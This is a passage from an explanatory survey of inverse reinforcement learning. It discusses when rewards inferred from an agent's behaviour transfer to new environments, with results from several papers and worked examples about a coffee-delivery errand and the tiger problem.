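The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the policies exactly. With limited data, two environments can satisfy it and still be nearly useless for separating equivalent rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each step spent in the second. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. In the second, one action in one state shifts the transition probabilities by a small ε. The rank condition holds for any ε above zero.

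But when an agent's actions barely matter, it chooses almost at random, whatever its reward. The opposite reward, which subtracts 1 for each step in the second state, therefore fits both sets of behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the second state, an agent trained on this opposite reward keeps leaving and loses about half of the available return.

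Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of degree. Each environment has a set of reward changes that an observer cannot detect there. They measure the angles between the two sets, leaving out the constants that both contain. A small angle means some change is almost undetectable in both environments, so the observer needs very accurate data to rule it out. If the angles are large enough, a reward that fits both agents well enough will transfer to any other dynamics.

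Observing more agents in the same environment does not replace observing behaviour in a second one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses behaviour from several imperfect agents, each with a known limit on how far it falls short of the best possible return. Only the rewards under which no agent exceeds its limit are kept. Each added agent can rule out more rewards, especially if it does things the others never did. But potential shaping never changes how far an agent falls short, so their behaviour cannot determine the potential.

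### Choosing the environments

Collecting behaviour in many environments takes a lot of resources. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer choose where to watch the agent next. The method first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment whose demonstrations would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

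They proved that the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In an environment outside the set, there can be a second loss that more data can't remove, caused by parts of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments. In the errand, an observer who can only watch buildings where the kitchen door sticks could watch forever without learning the potential of the office.

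In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that cycled through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because an agent that cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the places it can reach.

In another test, Villin and colleagues used random environments that differed to varying degrees, then tried the inferred rewards in 1,000 new ones. The largest loss was 0.126 for the version without the first phase, 0.136 for the full method, 0.196 for cycling through the environments and 0.244 for watching behaviour in only one. The guarantees apply only to the full method, and the theory requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features. All the tests used small environments that a computer can solve exactly.

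All of these methods assume that the reward stays the same while the environment changes, and that the agent has fully adapted to each environment. Neither assumption is certain to hold for people. The methods also assume that the reward depends on the state and action, not on the outcome. If it does depend on the outcome, each environment reveals only the average reward for each state and action, so finding the separate rewards for an action with five possible outcomes requires environments with five different sets of probabilities.

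### Changing the agent's memory or information

An experimenter can also change what the agent remembers without changing the building. In the errand, taking the cup away in the hall separated two memories that ordinary behaviour could not. If the soft-optimal agent does not expect the theft, it heads for the office 10% of the time if its choices depend on whether it has the coffee and 94% of the time if they depend on the last end room, so a few trials are enough to tell which memory it uses.

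But a surprise of this kind does not reveal the potential, because it puts the agent in an augmented state, such as "hall without coffee", where the observer already knew what it would do. If the experimenter creates a combination that never occurs naturally, such as an agent in the kitchen without coffee, the observer learns how the agent behaves there, but the new state adds another free number to the potential.

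The experimenter can learn about the potential only if the change is regular enough for the agent to plan around it. Suppose the agent learns that its coffee disappears half the time as it leaves the kitchen. This changes how its memory develops, so it counts as a second environment. Under the equations, the potential must be the same in the hall with and without coffee, which rules out the shaped reward.

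Changing an agent's information can show whether its behaviour is due to its reward or to a mistaken belief. Two of the agents in the tiger problem listened once and then opened the door opposite the sound. The first judged its hearing correctly and lost only 20 if it met the tiger, while the second lost 100 but overrated its hearing. If a source that both agents trust tells them that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, the first agent opens the right-hand door at once. The second would expect to lose 6.5 by opening it, so it listens first, because it thinks one more sound will make it almost certain where the tiger is. Their choices now differ because the experimenter has set their belief directly, without relying on their hearing.

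These experiments require access to the agent's memory, which an observer seldom has. A developer can edit the notes that a language model keeps between sessions, but a biologist usually cannot edit what a mouse remembers. The experimenter also needs to know where the agent stores the relevant fact, and the agent has to accept the change. An agent that notices a contradiction between its notes and its surroundings may react to the contradiction, and that reaction would reveal little about its reward.

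### Restricting the reward

An observer who cannot change the environment can still assume that the reward depends on fewer variables. Behaviour in one building determined the errand's reward up to a constant once the observer assumed that the reward depended only on the five states, including "just delivered". The observer can also apply this reward to the new building without guessing. Dropping the coffee leads to "hall without coffee", whose reward the observer already knows, so the observer predicts that the agent will keep delivering.

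Rolland and colleagues give a version of the rank condition for rewards that are weighted sums of a few chosen features. They tested it on an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. The firm cannot influence its productivity, so without restrictions on the reward, no number of environments would determine it. When the reward was restricted to three features (output, remaining capital and investment), two environments determined it exactly, including the constant.

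The assumption may be wrong. Suppose an agent's true reward is the shaped one, with 0 for dropping a cup. In the old building, it behaves exactly like an agent that wants to deliver coffee. An observer who restricts the reward to the five states will conclude with no ambiguity that the agent wants deliveries, and won't expect it to start leaving cups in the hall.

### Using a reward that remains ambiguous

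An observer can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward compatible with two observed environments leads to the right behaviour in a third if and only if watching the agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. An observer who has seen the kitchen door work perfectly and seen it stick one time in five can therefore predict how the agent will behave if it sticks half the time. The potential is the same on both sides of the door, so the extra term is zero, whatever the other free numbers are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a guarantee for small changes to a single observed environment, provided that the possible rewards are bounded.

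For larger changes, the observer must pick one reward from the class. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a generalised anchor, which fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. They compare two ways of using data from the old and new environments. One estimates the reward and then plans with it, so errors in the first stage carry into the second. The other solves for both together, which cancels the main effect of one kind of error in the first stage. With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer, so neither can correct a wrong anchor.

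Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider an observer who has no basis for choosing an anchor. They argue that picking an arbitrary reward that fits is too optimistic and that preparing for the worst one can be too cautious. They propose planning with the average of the candidates and derive a formula for this average. The class of candidates is unbounded, so the observer has to average over a bounded part of it. They show that the usual choice, all rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour, and they choose a different region to remove this bias.

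In the errand, averaging only the original and the shaped reward gives a potential of ½ on "hall with coffee". This is below the threshold of 0.79, so the agent delivers the coffee even with no penalty for dropping it. If the shaped reward had a potential of 2 instead of 1, the average would be 1, and the agent would drop the coffee again.
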